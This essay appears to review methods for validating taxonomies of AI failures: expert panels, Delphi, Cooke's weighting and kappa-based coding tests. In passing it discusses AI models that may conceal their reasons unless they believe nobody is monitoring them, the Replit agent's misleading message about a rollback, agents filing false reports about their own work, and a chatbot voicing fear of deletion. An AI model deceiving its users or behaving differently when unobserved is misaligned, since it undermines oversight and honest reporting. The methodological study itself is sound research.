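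Neither group moved substantially towards the other during the project. By the participants' own estimates, one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between them, or one percentage point. They were closer on whether AI would severely harm humanity over the next thousand years, including outcomes short of extinction, with a median forecast of 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. Part of the disagreement was therefore about *when* things would go wrong, which a question that ends in 2100 can't separate from *whether* they will. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlights the sceptics' concern about the next thousand years. Largely the same team published a journal article on the subject, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (2025).

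In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% described the outcome as complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. This can be the most useful result for a taxonomy, because it may show that a disputed category contains two different failures.

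If both sides must accept a test, they may settle on one that concerns something peripheral to their theories. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports an experiment from an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that the search for predictions from every theory can lead to such compromises.

The loan summariser in the study by Smith and colleagues would make a better subject. Its harsh language about some applicants could be a way of concealing its reasons, or it could be a reflex. The two camps could agree to test this by convincing the model that nobody was monitoring it. The model should start to mention nationality again if it was concealing its reasons, and carry on as before if the harsh language was a reflex. The result would be evidence about whether the case belongs under strategic deception. This kind of experiment couldn't settle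 how critics of Google's Viking pictures should weigh historical accuracy against variety.

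## When agreement among experts is evidence that they are right

After a panel has worked through its disagreements, nearly all its members may support most of the remaining categories. This agreement is stronger or weaker evidence that the categories are right depending on how the experts reached it.

Suppose 20 experts vote on whether the Replit agent's message about the rollback was strategic deception, and 15 say that it was. The vote is good evidence of deception if three things are true:

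- The experts are *competent*, meaning that each is more likely to be right than wrong on this question.
- Their errors are at least partly *independent*, so they don't all go wrong for the same reason.
- They agree *because of the evidence*, and not because they know what the majority thinks.

Suppose 20 experts vote 15 to 5 that an AI failure was a case of deception. If each expert has a 70% chance of being right and they err independently, each yes vote multiplies the odds of deception by 0.7/0.3, and each no vote divides them by the same ratio. The ten-vote margin therefore multiplies the odds by (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. If each expert has only a 40% chance of being right, the same vote divides the odds by about 58. If all 20 vote yes because they read the same analysis, and its author has a 70% chance of being right, their votes are only as much evidence as the author's opinion alone,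 which multiplies the odds by about 2.3.

### Competence without feedback

Weather forecasters soon find out whether they were right. In *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, Rowe and Wright (2001) use them as an example of experts with detailed records of past performance, and say that most forecasting tasks lack such records.

An engineer who thinks a missing file crashed an agent can restore the file and run the agent again. But a researcher who labels a message as deceptive may never learn whether it was, and can make the same mistake for years. The same panel may therefore be competent at identifying "badly formatted input" but little better than chance at identifying "strategic deception".

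Research from other fields suggests that credentials are a poor substitute for feedback. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) describes eight sets of expert forecasts of US national product between 1953 and 1963. The experts were wrong by $10 billion on average, compared with $12 billion for assuming that the previous year's increase would repeat.

OBrien also describes a study in which 26 specialists and 25 housewives gave much the same forecasts about communication services in the home. The study compared the two groups' opinions with each other and not with what later happened, so it is weaker evidence against experts than it looks. Sackman (1975), in *Delphi Critique*, describes a 1950 study that did check its forecasts. The better-informed half of its participants scored 56% on short-term predictions and the less-informed half 50%, a difference that could easily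 be due to chance.

Rowe and Wright cite an experiment in which computing staff and naval personnel estimated almanac figures over successive Delphi rounds. Their estimates became more accurate on questions in their own field but less accurate on other questions. A panel that votes on categories outside its competence may likewise end up less accurate than it started.

AI experts have a mixed record as forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which subject specialists and general forecasters with a record of accuracy made predictions about long-term risks. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The institute's 2025 review found that the specialists had given this a probability of 8.6% and the general forecasters 2.3%. The specialists were closer, but both groups had expected slower progress.

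These forecasts don't show that the same people would classify failures badly. Forecasters estimate how fast AI will improve, and events settle the question by a certain date, whereas people classifying failures decide which definition fits a case that has already happened. Someone could be badly wrong about when AI will win mathematics medals and still reliably tell a planning failure from a broken tool. A good forecaster may also have no idea where one category ends and another begins. Rowe and Wright report that expert opinion is generally more useful for assessing the present than for predicting change, which is mildly encouraging for taxonomies.

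### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Averaging many opinions helps because individual errors partly cancel out, but errors that everyone shares remain in the average.

Treat each expert's answer as the truth plus an error. If all *n* errors have variance σ² and the correlation between any two is *r*, the variance of the average is

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

A panel of *m* experts with independent errors would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the panel's *effective size*, the number of independent experts whose average would be equally accurate:

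*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 25 experts and a correlation *r* of 0.2, the panel's effective size is 25/5.8, or about 4.3. As the panel grows, its effective size approaches 1/*r*, so at this correlation it stays below 5 however many experts are added.

| Correlation between errors | 5 experts | 25 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 100 | None |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 16.8 | 20 |
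| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Ten experts whose errors correlate at 0.05 have an effective size of 6.9. If their errors correlated at 0.2, no number of experts could reach that size. After the first dozen or so people, a team therefore usually gains more by adding someone with a different background than someone else from the same field. Rowe and Wright recommend five to 20 experts with varied knowledge.

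Two experiments compared panel sizes, one using panels of five to 11 people and the other three to 11, and neither found a clear difference in accuracy. Correlation between the experts' judgments may explain this. At a correlation of 0.2, going from five experts to 11 raises the effective panel size only from 2.8 to 3.7, and a small experiment could easily miss such a small improvement.

AI experts can make the same errors for many reasons, one being that most of them have read the same papers and taxonomies. Recruitment can make this worse. Sackman points out that organisers are tempted to invite people they know or people their acquaintances recommend, because this is quick and fewer people refuse. The panellists are then likely to think alike. In one experiment that Rowe and Wright describe, all the panellists had the same information, so they had nothing to learn from one another, and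 Delphi did no better than a simple average.

To estimate *r*, a team needs questions with known answers, so that it can check whether people who miss one tend to miss it in the same direction. The panel's agreement on a question isn't enough, because answers cluster just as tightly when everyone makes the same mistake as when everyone is right. Both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, so averaging their forecasts would not have removed the error.

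### Sackman's attack on Delphi

Harold Sackman wrote the best-known critique of the Delphi method while working at RAND, which had invented the method. RAND published it as *Delphi Assessment* in 1974, and the book followed a year later.

Sackman's main objection is that panellists answer independently only in the first round. After that, they see the group's median and know that the organisers will publish a median as the best estimate. In his view, this in effect gives the panel the "correct" answer, and he calls the result "specious consensus".

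He compares it to an experiment that Muzafer Sherif reported in 1936. Sherif put people in a dark room with one fixed point of light, which seems to drift because the eye has nothing to compare it with, and asked them how far it moved. When people heard one another's estimates, their answers converged on a shared figure within a few sessions, although the light had not moved. A panel asked to place the boundary between two vague categories could converge in the same way. But the analogy shows only that this is possible, since Sherif's subjects weren't experts and had no reasons to exchange.

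Sackman also argues that comparing first-round answers with later ones is misleading, because adding a median and a page of comments to an item changes the question. He objects to vague one-sentence items because each expert can imagine a different event. He also argues that anonymity leaves nobody accountable. The organiser only reports what the experts thought, the experts are not named, and users can say that they took the best advice available.

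Sackman bases his claim that experts add little partly on exercises with his own graduate students. He asked them to put future developments in computing and science in order, and compared their rankings with those of an expert panel from 1964. The correlation was typically about 0.70. However, the students made their predictions about six years after the experts did, and Sackman calls the exercises informal and doesn't claim they are valid.

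He concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that organisations should stop using it until experiments supported it. He had examined about 150 studies but few applications, and he called his conclusion about the results of most Delphi studies "suggested, but not proven".

In 1975, the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to responses to Sackman's critique of Delphi. OBrien reports that Olaf Helmer, one of Delphi's inventors, called the critique a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconceptions. Helmer also admitted that the technique was open to many justified criticisms and needed more research. Twiss held that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support, but thought that publication by RAND had given them some credibility. In 1978, OBrien found that Delphi's validity had still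 not been established after 25 years of use.

Some of Sackman's objections apply to any bad questionnaire, and a team can meet them by writing precise definitions and publishing how it chose its panel. The objection about independence is harder to meet because feedback is part of the method. A team that wants to use agreement as evidence should therefore report the first-round ratings separately.

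### What later experiments found

Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviews experiments comparing Delphi with other methods. Delphi was more accurate than "statistical groups", in which researchers average the answers of people who never interact, in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary group discussion in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that it outperforms other structured methods.

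The 12 wins are less impressive when examined individually. In their later chapter, Rowe and Wright explain that only five of those studies reported significant gains in accuracy over the rounds, and that two of the five may be analyses of the same data. In another five, Delphi was better more often than not, or better by a statistically insignificant amount. The last two found gains only under certain conditions. In one, Delphi improved predictions of *when* an event would occur but not of *whether* it would.

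In the two studies where Delphi underperformed, its answers got worse between the first round and the last on seven of eight questions in one study and three of four in the other. A count of studies also doesn't show how large the gains were.

Experiments comparing Delphi with group discussion may understate how accurate discussion can be. Sackman examined one of the early experiments that favoured Delphi and found that its discussion groups had no leader, spent a fixed time on each question and had to vote openly. A competent chair might have made them much more accurate. Rowe and Wright likewise warn that the groups in these studies are highly simplified versions of real ones.

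The evidence suggests that Delphi is probably somewhat better than averaging the same people's first answers and usually better than an unstructured meeting. But many of the experiments used students, and the questions had checkable answers, such as almanac figures. A panel's vote on whether "strategic deception" is a sound category can't be checked this way. The experiments therefore support Delphi as a way to pool knowledge that a panel already has, but they can't show that a panel voting on such a category has the relevant knowledge.

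The same literature offers some evidence that people move toward the group's view even when no one gives them arguments for it. Sackman cites a 1969 RAND finding that showing people the group's median produced as much consensus as showing them the median with arguments.

Convergence doesn't make experts more accurate. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright asked one set of people to reconsider their forecasts with no feedback, showed a second set the group's averages, and showed a third set other people's reasons without any averages. People who saw only reasons changed their forecasts least, but they tended to move towards the right answer, and their accuracy improved most. The larger changes in the other two groups did not tend to bring people closer to the truth.

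The team behind a taxonomy could show half its expert panel only the comments from the first round of voting and the other half only the average ratings, then ask everyone to vote again. If the half that saw the averages moves towards the majority and the half that saw the comments barely moves, most of the apparent consensus comes from seeing the averages. A team that can't split its panel can at least show everyone the comments first and hold back the averages until they have voted again.

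### Weighting experts by their answers to known questions

A team that doubts some of its experts' competence could give more weight to the better ones, once it has identified them. Rowe and Wright found mixed evidence that self-rated expertise, which is easy to collect, predicts accuracy. In one study, averaging only the answers of people who scored well on an external measure of expertise improved the estimate, but choosing people by their own confidence didn't.

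Roger Cooke proposed a more demanding method, known as the *classical model*, in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). It works as follows:

1. An analyst writes *seed questions*, to which the analyst knows the answers and the experts don't. For each, an expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.
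2. The three values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true answers should fall into these ranges about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, miss these proportions by at least as much as this expert did.
3. The *information score* measures how concentrated the expert's estimates are. Someone who gives enormously wide ranges is seldom wrong but tells you little.
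4. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and sets the weight to zero if calibration falls below a cut-off.
5. The analyst combines the experts' estimates using these weights, and can choose the cut-off that makes the combined estimate score best on the seed questions. The same weights then apply to the questions whose answers nobody knows.

For the calibration score, let *s*ᵢ be the share of true answers that fell into range *i* and *p*ᵢ the share that should have. With *N* seed questions, the analyst calculates

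2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

and looks up the probability of a value at least this large in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. This is an approximation, but it separates good experts from bad ones very sharply. Here are three experts who each answered 20 questions:

| True answers in each of the four ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
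| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 |

The third expert was badly overconfident, since half the answers fell outside a range that should have contained 90% of them, and would get almost no weight, however eminent. The analyst should set the weights using only some of the seed questions, then test whether the weighted estimate is more accurate than a simple average on the rest.

For a taxonomy, the hard part is writing the seed questions. Some could be about published findings. For example, an expert who hasn't read the study by Li and colleagues could estimate what share of failures in its GitHub episodes occurred while the agent was carrying out its task, and the analyst could compare the estimate with the published figure. Such a question fits Cooke's format, but it tests knowledge of bug reports rather than the ability to classify a failure.

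Planted faults would come closer, because the engineer who sets them up knows the answers. An engineer could rig a tool so that it sometimes falsely reports to an agent that no backup exists. Experts would then read the agent's message to the user, without the tool's output, and give the probability that the tool had misinformed the agent. The scoring would have to change because each answer is yes or no. For example, the agent should turn out to have been misinformed in about 80% of the cases to which an expert gives an 80% probability.

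Even this would leave the most contested categories untested, because the engineer can plant false information but not an intention to deceive. An expert who does well on broken tools may also be no better than others on deception, so it would be risky to weight experts' judgments about deception by their accuracy on broken tools.

Rowe and Wright note that when there is enough objective data to rate forecasters, there is often enough to replace them with a statistical model. Similarly, a team that knows the correct category for 50 cases could use them to rank its experts, but it would probably learn more by using them to test the taxonomy.

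### Panels simulated by language models

Language models don't drop out of a Delphi panel, and they can complete a questionnaire in minutes. In December 2025, Khan and Prithula's *(Ψ) PSI-Delphi* used three of them as a panel on education policy. Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3 each scored, on a scale from 5 to 10, how strongly regulators are obliged to protect six things, including students, data and institutions.

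Before scoring, each model had to restate the task and define its key terms, and the method excludes any model that misunderstands. The models then gave scores with reasons. In the second round, they saw the average scores and anonymous summaries of one another's scores and reasons, and could revise their own. After two rounds they agreed almost completely. They ranked students first with a score of 10, followed by "epistemic integrity" (the truthfulness and quality of knowledge) with 9.5.

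Khan and Prithula argue that the method is cheap, works for very large taxonomies and leaves a complete record of prompts and answers. This makes it useful for trying out a questionnaire or finding ambiguous definitions before taking up human experts' time. They also warn that models lack lived experience, invent facts and may reproduce biases in their training data, so they recommend the method as a complement to human panels.

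The models' agreement adds little evidence, because different companies train their models on heavily overlapping text and the models may make the same errors. If their errors correlated at 0.8, three models would provide only as much evidence as 1.15 independent models, and a thousand would provide less than 1.25 would. The 0.8 is only an illustration, because Khan and Prithula designed the method for questions with no ground truth, where nobody can measure the models' errors or how closely they correlate. Running one model many times doesn't help either, because it mostly shows how consistent that model's answers are.

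Sackman's question about majority pressure also applies to the second round. One model raised its score for data from 6 to 8 and for educational processes from 5 to 7, and lowered its score for institutions from 7 to 5.5. Four of its five revised scores matched another panellist's first-round scores. It gave reasons for each change, but a model can produce a plausible reason for any change. Another model defended its score for data partly by saying that it "aligns with the group's mean".

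The published results also appear to contain a mistake, which shows up when they are compared with these revisions. The table of first-round scores lists the first of these models as giving 7 for data, 6 for processes and 5 for institutions. Those scores, and the ones for epistemic integrity and society, contradict the starting scores in the model's own revision notes. The scores seem to be beside the wrong items. Khan and Prithula report a first-round *intraclass correlation*, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, of 0.92. With the scores from the revision notes, it falls to 0.75, which on their own scale takes agreement from "excellent" to the very bottom of "good". The panel therefore started further apart than the published figure indicates, and more of its final agreement came after the models had seen one another's answers.

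A more useful experiment would give human and simulated panels the same questions with known answers and check whether the two kinds of panel make the same mistakes. If they don't, adding models to a human panel could increase its effective size.

### Agreement as a convention

Someone who accepts all these doubts can still defend using consensus to settle definitions. In 2006, astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. The vote settled how to use the word, but astronomers learned nothing new about Pluto from it. Similarly, a panel can decide whether "false report by an agent about its own work" includes reports that are false because a faulty tool gave the agent wrong information, and neither choice would be a factual error.

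Agreement on definitions is valuable. If AI companies defined "false report" in as many ways as patient-safety researchers once defined "error", a regulator would learn very little from comparing their totals. Almost any clear, shared definition would be better.

Correlated errors and majority pressure matter much less when experts are choosing a shared definition. Drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, and it makes no difference if most of them do so only because everyone else does. Similarly, an expert who slightly prefers another definition has good reason to give way once 80% of the panel has settled on one. In a vote about facts, giving way would destroy evidence by hiding the expert's own judgment.

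A panel that sets a convention needs to include the engineers, auditors and incident reporters who will have to use it. Specialists in deception may understand the subject better, but their agreement doesn't commit the people who fill in bug reports to using the convention. Even if everyone votes for a boundary, it will be useless if it depends on information nobody records. A definition that everyone adopts early can also be hard to change later.

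A convention can include a factual claim, which agreement alone can't make true. A panel can choose to call a group of cases "strategic deception", but that doesn't mean the agents in those cases intended to deceive. A simple test for a factual claim is whether the whole panel could be wrong about it. If all 20 experts agree that the Replit agent knew about the rollback, they could all be mistaken, whereas agreeing that the category covers misinformed agents just sets a rule for using the label.

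Teams can vote separately on a category's definition and on what causes the failures it covers. The agreed definition can go into the taxonomy as a rule, while the agreed cause should appear as expert opinion, with the evidence behind it. Even the definition needs more than a vote, because 20 people can approve the same wording and each understand it differently.

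## Testing whether people assign cases to the same categories

In a coding test, several people sort the same cases into a taxonomy's categories without consulting one another, and the team then compares their answers.

### Running a coding test

Suppose a team wants to test the category "false report by an agent about its own work". The team starts with a *codebook*, which gives each category's definition, examples, near misses that don't belong, and a rule for cases that fit two categories. The entry for this category might require that the agent made a claim about what it had done or the state of the system, and that the log contradicts the claim. It might also count the claim even if a faulty tool misled the agent.

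Coders find it easier to apply a definition that they can turn into yes-or-no questions. *AgentRx* (2026), which presents a method for diagnosing agents' failures from their logs, has one category for agents that depart from a correct plan and another for agents that form the wrong plan. Coders tell the two categories apart by asking whether the plan was correct.

In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) sorted students' mistakes in online maths tutoring into five categories, such as "conceptual gap" and "procedural slip". Their coders went through the categories in a fixed order and chose the first that fitted. This makes it easier for coders to agree but hides overlap between categories, because a mistake that fits two always goes into the earlier one.

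The test needs cases that played no part in writing the codebook, because reusing development cases shows only whether the definitions fit the examples that inspired them. Cohn and colleagues set aside 330 student responses for developing their codebook and kept 100 others for the test. They revised the codebook over about ten rounds, trying each version on responses that had not prompted the change.

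The coders should resemble the people who will use the taxonomy. They shouldn't include its authors, who know what they meant even where the wording is unclear. Coders can work through practice cases first if future users will get the same practice.

The form also needs a "none of these" option for cases the taxonomy doesn't cover and a "not enough information" option for cases where the evidence is too thin to choose a category. When Li and colleagues matched their 65 types of agent failure to MAST's 14 modes, the types with no counterpart accounted for 63% of their GitHub episodes. Coders who had to assign all those episodes to MAST modes would often pick the closest label, and they might well agree on it even though it doesn't fit.

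A team should calculate agreement from the coders' first answers, before anyone discusses them. In *AgentAsk* (2025), a study of how errors spread between agents, annotators reviewed 824 logs in several rounds of cross-checking and adjudication "to achieve consistent results". The paper reports agreement of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Anyone who cites that figure needs to know whether it measures agreement before or after those rounds. A team can publish both sets of labels.

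### What kappa corrects for

Raw agreement makes coders look more reliable on rare categories than they are. Suppose two coders check 100 agent logs for strategic deception. Both answer no for 90 logs and yes for two, and each coder is the only one to answer yes for another four. Their raw agreement is 92%, but they agree on only two of the ten logs that either coder marked yes.

They agree on 92% of the logs, but two people who each picked six logs at random and called them deceptive would agree on about 89%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far coders improve on chance:

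κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the proportion of cases on which the coders agreed, and *p*ₑ is the proportion expected if each coder had assigned the same number of yes and no answers to cases at random. Each coder answered yes 6% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or 0.8872. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872)/(1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

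The same eight disagreements do much less damage to a common category:

| Category | Both yes | Both no | Disagree | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 2 | 90 | 8 | 92% | 89% | 0.29 |
| Common | 46 | 46 | 8 | 92% | 50% | 0.84 |

The low kappa reflects a real problem with the rare category, although some statisticians regard it as a flaw in the measure because the coders disagree equally often in both rows. When one coder reports deception, the other agrees only two times in six, so an auditor's list of deceptive agents would depend heavily on who drew it up. This fraction, called *positive agreement*, is easier to interpret than kappa, and it makes sense to report both.

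Kappa is also very uncertain for rare categories. If one coder had answered yes to one more of the disputed logs, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.42. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 0.29 runs from −0.18 to 0.76, which is too wide to be of much use. To reduce this uncertainty, the team can add logs that it expects to contain deception. The new kappa would then apply to that mixture and not to ordinary logs, so the team should report how it chose them.

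Researchers often use a related measure, *Fleiss' kappa*, for three or more coders. They also tend to describe the results with adjectives. In 1977 J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed calling values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", and acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary. Whether 0.7 is good enough depends on what people will do with the labels. It may be fine for deciding which logs to read first, but not for deciding which company has to recall a product.

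### The *Psychopathia Machinalis* pilot

The pilot test of *Psychopathia Machinalis* shows how much a test's design can affect its result. Twelve colleagues responded to an open invitation. Three described themselves as novices in AI, six as adepts and three as experts. Each participant read 20 short descriptions of incidents and chose the best of three diagnoses for every incident.

On average, 83.8% of participants, or about ten of the 12, chose the most common answer. Pure guessing would produce about 47.8%. This is higher than the one-in-three chance of guessing a given option because the participants' own choices determined which answer was most common. With 12 people and three options, the leading answer must get at least four votes, and it would get 5.7 on average if everyone guessed. If participants could rule out one option each time and guessed between the other two, the figure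 would be about 61%.

The participants clearly did better than that, but they may not have needed the taxonomy. Someone who had never seen the definitions could match words in the descriptions to words in the options. One description ends with researchers concluding that a model "lies about its own reasoning", and one of its options is "Lies about its own reasoning process". Another has a chatbot "expressing fear of deletion", and the matching option is "Expresses fear of being shut down or deleted". The description of AlphaDev's faulty sorting routine gives conflicting subagents as the cause, and its options are conflicting subagents, an AI so "nice" that it lies, and an AI with imaginary companions.

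The form had no "none of these" option, even for the caching bug and Knight Capital's trading code. The pilot also left much of the taxonomy untested. The taxonomy has 32 dysfunctions and the pilot used only 20 incidents so, barring ties, at least 12 dysfunctions were never the most common answer for any incident.

The paper reports a kappa of 0.70 for only one of the three possible pairs of experts. If chance agreement was one in three, 0.70 means the two agreed on 16 of the 20 incidents, and the 95% interval for kappa is roughly 0.44 to 0.96. But it is unclear how to calculate chance agreement here, because kappa normally assumes that every case could go into any category, and each incident came with its own three options.

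*Psychopathia Machinalis* calls the pilot small and preliminary, but concludes that the categories are "intuitive and functionally distinct". A better test of that claim would let raters choose from all 32 diagnoses or decline to choose, and would use case descriptions written by someone who hadn't read the taxonomy.

### MAST and later studies of agent failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* reports a kappa of 0.88 for MAST, higher than the pilot's figure. Its abstract describes the agreement between expert annotators as part of the process that produced the modes. The figure is therefore better evidence that people close to the taxonomy share its definitions than that newcomers would apply them the same way. Because 0.88 is an average, agreement on a few modes could also be much lower.

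Two later studies kept testing more separate from writing the categories. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu et al., 2025) studied teams of AI agents that answer medical questions together. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu et al., 2026) adapted MAST's categories to help repair failed runs of agent teams.

| Study | Who coded what | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
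| MAST (in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*) | Expert annotators, while developing the taxonomy from 150 traces | Kappa 0.88 |
| *AgentAsk* | Several annotators, 824 logs, with rounds of adjudication | Fleiss' kappa 0.84 |
| *AgentRx* | Three annotators, 30 logs | "Near perfect", meaning 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Two clinical experts, 360 fresh logs | Mean kappa 0.76 |
| Luan and colleagues | Three annotators, 536 failed runs | Fleiss' kappa 0.574 for the exact set of categories |

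The harder tests produced the lower figures. This doesn't prove that the other taxonomies would do worse under the same conditions, because the studies also differ in their categories, logs and coders. *AgentRx* concludes from its result that its taxonomy is well defined, but 30 logs are limited evidence for that, especially for categories that appear in only one or two of them.

Zhu and colleagues derived ten failure modes from 720 logs. Two clinical experts then independently coded 360 other logs and found no failure that fell outside the ten. This supports the taxonomy's coverage as well as its reliability, although the new logs came from the same six systems and six sets of medical questions as the old ones.

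Luan and colleagues ran 200 web tasks on three systems and kept the 536 runs that failed. Their annotators all had software development experience and practised on examples first. Three of them then independently marked every category that applied to each run.

| Category in Luan and colleagues | Two annotators agree | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Violates a constraint of the task | 93.9% | 0.696 |
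| Repeats itself or stalls | 79.2% | 0.374 |
| Leaves a problem during the run unresolved | 86.2% | 0.718 |
| Plan, action and outcome don't match | 88.4% | 0.688 |
| Exact combination of the four | 64.7% | 0.574 |

Annotators agreed more often about violated constraints than about unresolved problems, but kappa is slightly lower for violated constraints. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high here because annotators found violated constraints in most runs. Chance agreement is also high when a category is rare.

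The weak category is "repeats itself or stalls". Judging from the published figures, each annotator marked it in about a fifth of the runs, and a second annotator agreed only about half the time. The category combines two of MAST's modes, repeating a step and not knowing when to stop. Both require annotators to judge when persistence becomes pointless, since an agent that retries a failed search may be stuck or may be sensibly checking for a temporary fault.

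Luan and colleagues wrote a rule for this boundary. The category applies only if the agent repeats itself after the log has shown that its plan can't work. One justified retry doesn't count, and neither does a retry with new information. Results for each category make this kind of repair possible, since the overall figure of 0.574 wouldn't have shown which categories needed clearer rules. Because they wrote the rule in response to these disagreements, testing whether it reduces them requires fresh runs.

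A fourth annotator reviewed everything and chose the final labels, and could overrule the other three. Each final annotation also recorded the exact step where the run went wrong. In 100 of the 536 runs, this combination of labels and step matched none of the first three annotations. The fourth annotator added "repeats itself or stalls" to 86 runs in which nobody else had marked it, and the final labels include it in 54% of all runs. The additions may be right, since the fourth annotator had the others' evidence to work from. But people who use these labels as ground truth are relying largely on one person's judgment for this category.

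Luan and colleagues also asked for a single primary category for each run, but at least one of the figures they report for this must be wrong. Pairs of annotators agreed 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62, which implies that about 85% of all their labels were for one category. In the final annotations, the most common primary category accounts for only 38%. To produce that change, the fourth annotator would have had to reject at least 740 of the 1,608 initial choices, but according to the paper's own counts, they could have rejected at most 674. The team has released the initial annotations, so anyone can recalculate the figures.

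### When coders see the intended answer

Some studies say experts validated their categories when the experts had only accepted someone else's classification. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, wrote 24 short scenarios for a survey of 960 Americans, each meant to illustrate one of 12 failure modes, such as hallucination or malicious use. Eight experts in responsible AI checked the scenarios, four to each.

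The experts first chose the failure modes they thought best explained each scenario. They then read the research team's explanation of why the intended mode fitted, and rated how much they agreed with it. The team counted a scenario as validated if at least three of the four experts agreed with the explanation, and 21 of the 24 scenarios passed.

Agreeing that an explanation is reasonable is much easier than arriving at it. If experts accepted any plausible explanation 85% of the time, about 21 of 24 scenarios would pass whether or not the categories were distinct.

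In four of the scenarios that passed, at least three of the four experts also included a failure mode the team hadn't intended among their first choices. In one, a chatbot drafts a letter contesting a parking ticket and cites legal precedents that don't exist. The team intended it to show "lack of transparency about model's capabilities/limitations", but at least three experts also chose hallucination. In another, players swap tricks for making a game produce sexual stories involving children. The team had classified this as "unanticipated use", but at least three experts saw "malicious use".

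Li, Bickersteth and colleagues listed these alternatives beside the scenarios and moved two of the three that failed to the categories the experts preferred. A scenario that illustrates two failures does little harm in a survey that asks the public what could go wrong. A team testing a taxonomy should instead report how often each expert's first choice included the intended category and how often it included others, and use the later ratings only to learn why the experts chose differently. One expert's comment points to a problem with "unanticipated use", since it is hard to say which uses of a general-purpose chatbot its makers didn't anticipate.

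### Psychiatry's experience with reliable labels

Coders can agree on which cases belong to a category that shouldn't exist. Until December 1973, the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. Two psychiatrists could have agreed almost perfectly on which patients fitted the description, but their kappa would have had no bearing on whether those patients were ill. The association's trustees removed the category for reasons other than poor agreement.

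Psychiatrists often disagreed about diagnoses before 1980, when the third edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) introduced explicit lists of symptoms, partly to make diagnoses more consistent. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports how consistently clinicians made diagnoses using the fifth edition. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, between four hours and two weeks apart. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder.

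Allen Frances, who had led the work on the fourth edition, was among those who attacked these results as too low. The organisers had argued before the results came out that a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 would be acceptable, which critics saw as lowering the standard. But the organisers also reasonably pointed out that some of the earlier, higher figures came from clinicians who had watched the same interview, so the patient couldn't tell them different things.

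When researchers test categories of AI failures, all the coders usually read the same log. A harder test would give them separate evidence about the same event. For the Replit deletion, one coder could work from Fortune's account and another from The Register's. If they chose different categories, the definitions might be clear but depend on details that reporters don't reliably include. A test on complete logs wouldn't detect this problem, which matters to anyone who plans to classify incidents from press reports.

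In 2013, Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, wrote that the strength of each edition of the DSM had been reliability, and "the weakness is its lack of validity". He objected that DSM diagnoses are based on agreement about clusters of symptoms, not on any laboratory measure.

The DSM lists nine symptoms of major depression, and a diagnosis requires at least five, including low mood or loss of interest. This allows 227 combinations of symptoms, and two patients with the same diagnosis may have only one symptom in common. Even if clinicians agreed perfectly on who meets the criteria, that wouldn't show that these patients have the same illness or need the same treatment.

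Coders may agree every time that a case belongs in a category such as "agent misuses a tool", even if the category groups failures with different causes. One agent may have invented a tool's arguments because it lost the instructions from its context, while another may have done so because it learned an outdated version of the tool during training. These failures need different fixes. Conversely, a low kappa may come from a poorly worded definition of a real phenomenon, which is a reason to rewrite the definition before giving up on the category.

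### Language models as coders

Coding thousands of logs by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. The MAST team built one such annotator. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of when agents should consult a stronger model, cites the annotator's accuracy as 94% and its kappa as 0.77 against experts' labels. If accuracy here means raw agreement, these figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, probably because most modes are absent from most traces.

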